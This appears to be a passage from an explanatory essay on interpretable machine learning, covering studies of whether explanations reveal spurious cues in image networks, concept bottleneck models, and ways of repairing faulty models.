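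One strange apartment is also very different from a lasting change in the cases a model receives. If a city began to build many one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms, that would be covariate shift, and people might learn to distrust the model as they saw more of its errors. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studies how people rely on models under covariate shift. Reliance affects whether people notice faults, since a person who accepts every prediction will not report one. But a person can ignore a model's bad advice for months without anyone repairing the model.

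### Explanations that miss unknown cues

Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied partly on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested the claim about explanations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by building networks with false cues of this kind.

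For a network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, the researchers pasted a hospital tag on the training images of children who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes, and counted how many it then reclassified into the class associated with the cue. They called a network faulty if it reclassified more than 85% of the images, and sound if it reclassified fewer than 10% for every cue.

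They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were warned about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
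|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty network. The pixel maps and concept scores may have raised some doubt, since the median answer fell from 4 to 3, but 3 is a neutral answer. With a warning, only the concept scores brought the median below 3. These scores come from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on a concept the user has defined, so someone has to think of hospital tags before TCAV can test whether the network relies on them.

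Pixel maps also tended to highlight the tag even in networks that ignored it, so a team relying on them could waste time repairing a fault that doesn't exist. For blurred backgrounds, the explanations were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a common score for comparing different types of explanation. A good score would show that an explanation contains a usable sign of the fault, but people would still have to notice and understand it.

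Adebayo and colleagues' results support Rudin's distrust of explanations but contradict her remark that an explanation would have exposed the X-ray problem. They don't show that an interpretable model would have done better, because the experiment did not include one. A reader of an additive model of patient records can find the asthma graph without suspecting asthma in advance, but an image network receives only pixels, so it has no separate graph for a hospital tag.

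### Concept bottlenecks and repairs inside networks

A concept bottleneck model gives an image network some of the readability of an additive model. It first estimates a list of named features and then calculates its prediction from these features alone. Suppose that such a model detects arthritis in knee X-rays and ends with this formula, in which each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

log-odds of arthritis = −3 + 2 × (bone spurs) + 2.5 × (narrowed joint)

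If the network detects both features, the predicted probability is 82%. A radiologist who sees that the joint is not narrowed can change the network's value for narrowing to 0, which lowers the probability to 27%. The radiologist doesn't need to know how the network processes pixels.

These corrections can also help locate the cause of a fault. If radiologists overrule "narrowed joint" on 3% of images from an old scanner and 30% from a new one, the part of the network that recognises narrowing probably needs new training images, while the final formula can stay as it is. If the named features are right but the diagnoses are still wrong, the relation between features and disease may have changed, and the team should revise the formula.

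However, overruling a feature corrects only one prediction, and the network will make the same mistake on the next image. Each check takes an expert's time, and the developers need labels for every feature in the training images as well as for the diagnosis. The list of features can also leave out something that matters. If the network passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgements, small differences between them can carry information about a cue that is not on the list, such as a hospital tag.

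It is also possible to alter an opaque network without redesigning it. Inside the network, each image becomes a long list of numbers, h. If a team can find a direction v, of length 1, along which these numbers move when a hospital tag is present, it can remove that component:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Later layers then receive the image's numbers without that part of the signal. This is much quicker than full retraining, but other directions may also carry information about the tag, and v may carry something useful. Wang and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work that changed particular neurons to alter generated images or the style of translations, because such methods control only a small part of a model's behaviour and their other effects are likely to be unknown.

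A team can instead change the training data. Adebayo and colleagues describe a method by Plumb and others that identifies associations a network may have learned, picks out the false ones, and adds training images to weaken them. After any of these repairs, the team can repeat the test that Adebayo and colleagues used to select their networks. If pasting a hospital tag on an X-ray changed the prediction in 90% of cases before the repair and in 5% after it, the repair has worked for that tag. The team still has to check accuracy on ordinary images, and the test cannot detect a cue that nobody has thought of.

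### Which steps the studies tested

| Study | Noticing a fault | Finding the cause | Repairing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | The researchers read the graphs | They proposed medical reasons | They described how to edit a graph |
| Wang and colleagues | Doctors and researchers read the graphs | A doctor proposed medical reasons | They edited two medical models, and seven data scientists tried the tool |
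| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 laypeople priced apartments | Not tested | Not tested |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people rated networks | Participants gave reasons for their ratings | Not tested |

None of these four studies timed a repair or followed a deployed model through a real distribution shift, so they can't show that people correct interpretable models faster. The work on additive models does show that a person can make a precise repair without retraining once they know what to change.

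The benefit of quick edits depends on how long the other steps take. A hospital might take 60 days to notice a fault from patients' outcomes, 10 days to find the cause, one day to repair the model and 14 days to test the repair, for a total of 85 days. Editing a curve in ten minutes instead of a day would cut the total by about 1%, and halving the time needed to find the cause would cut it by about 6%. But if a doctor who knew that treatment had changed read the curves and spotted the outdated one in the first week, the hospital would save more than 50 days.
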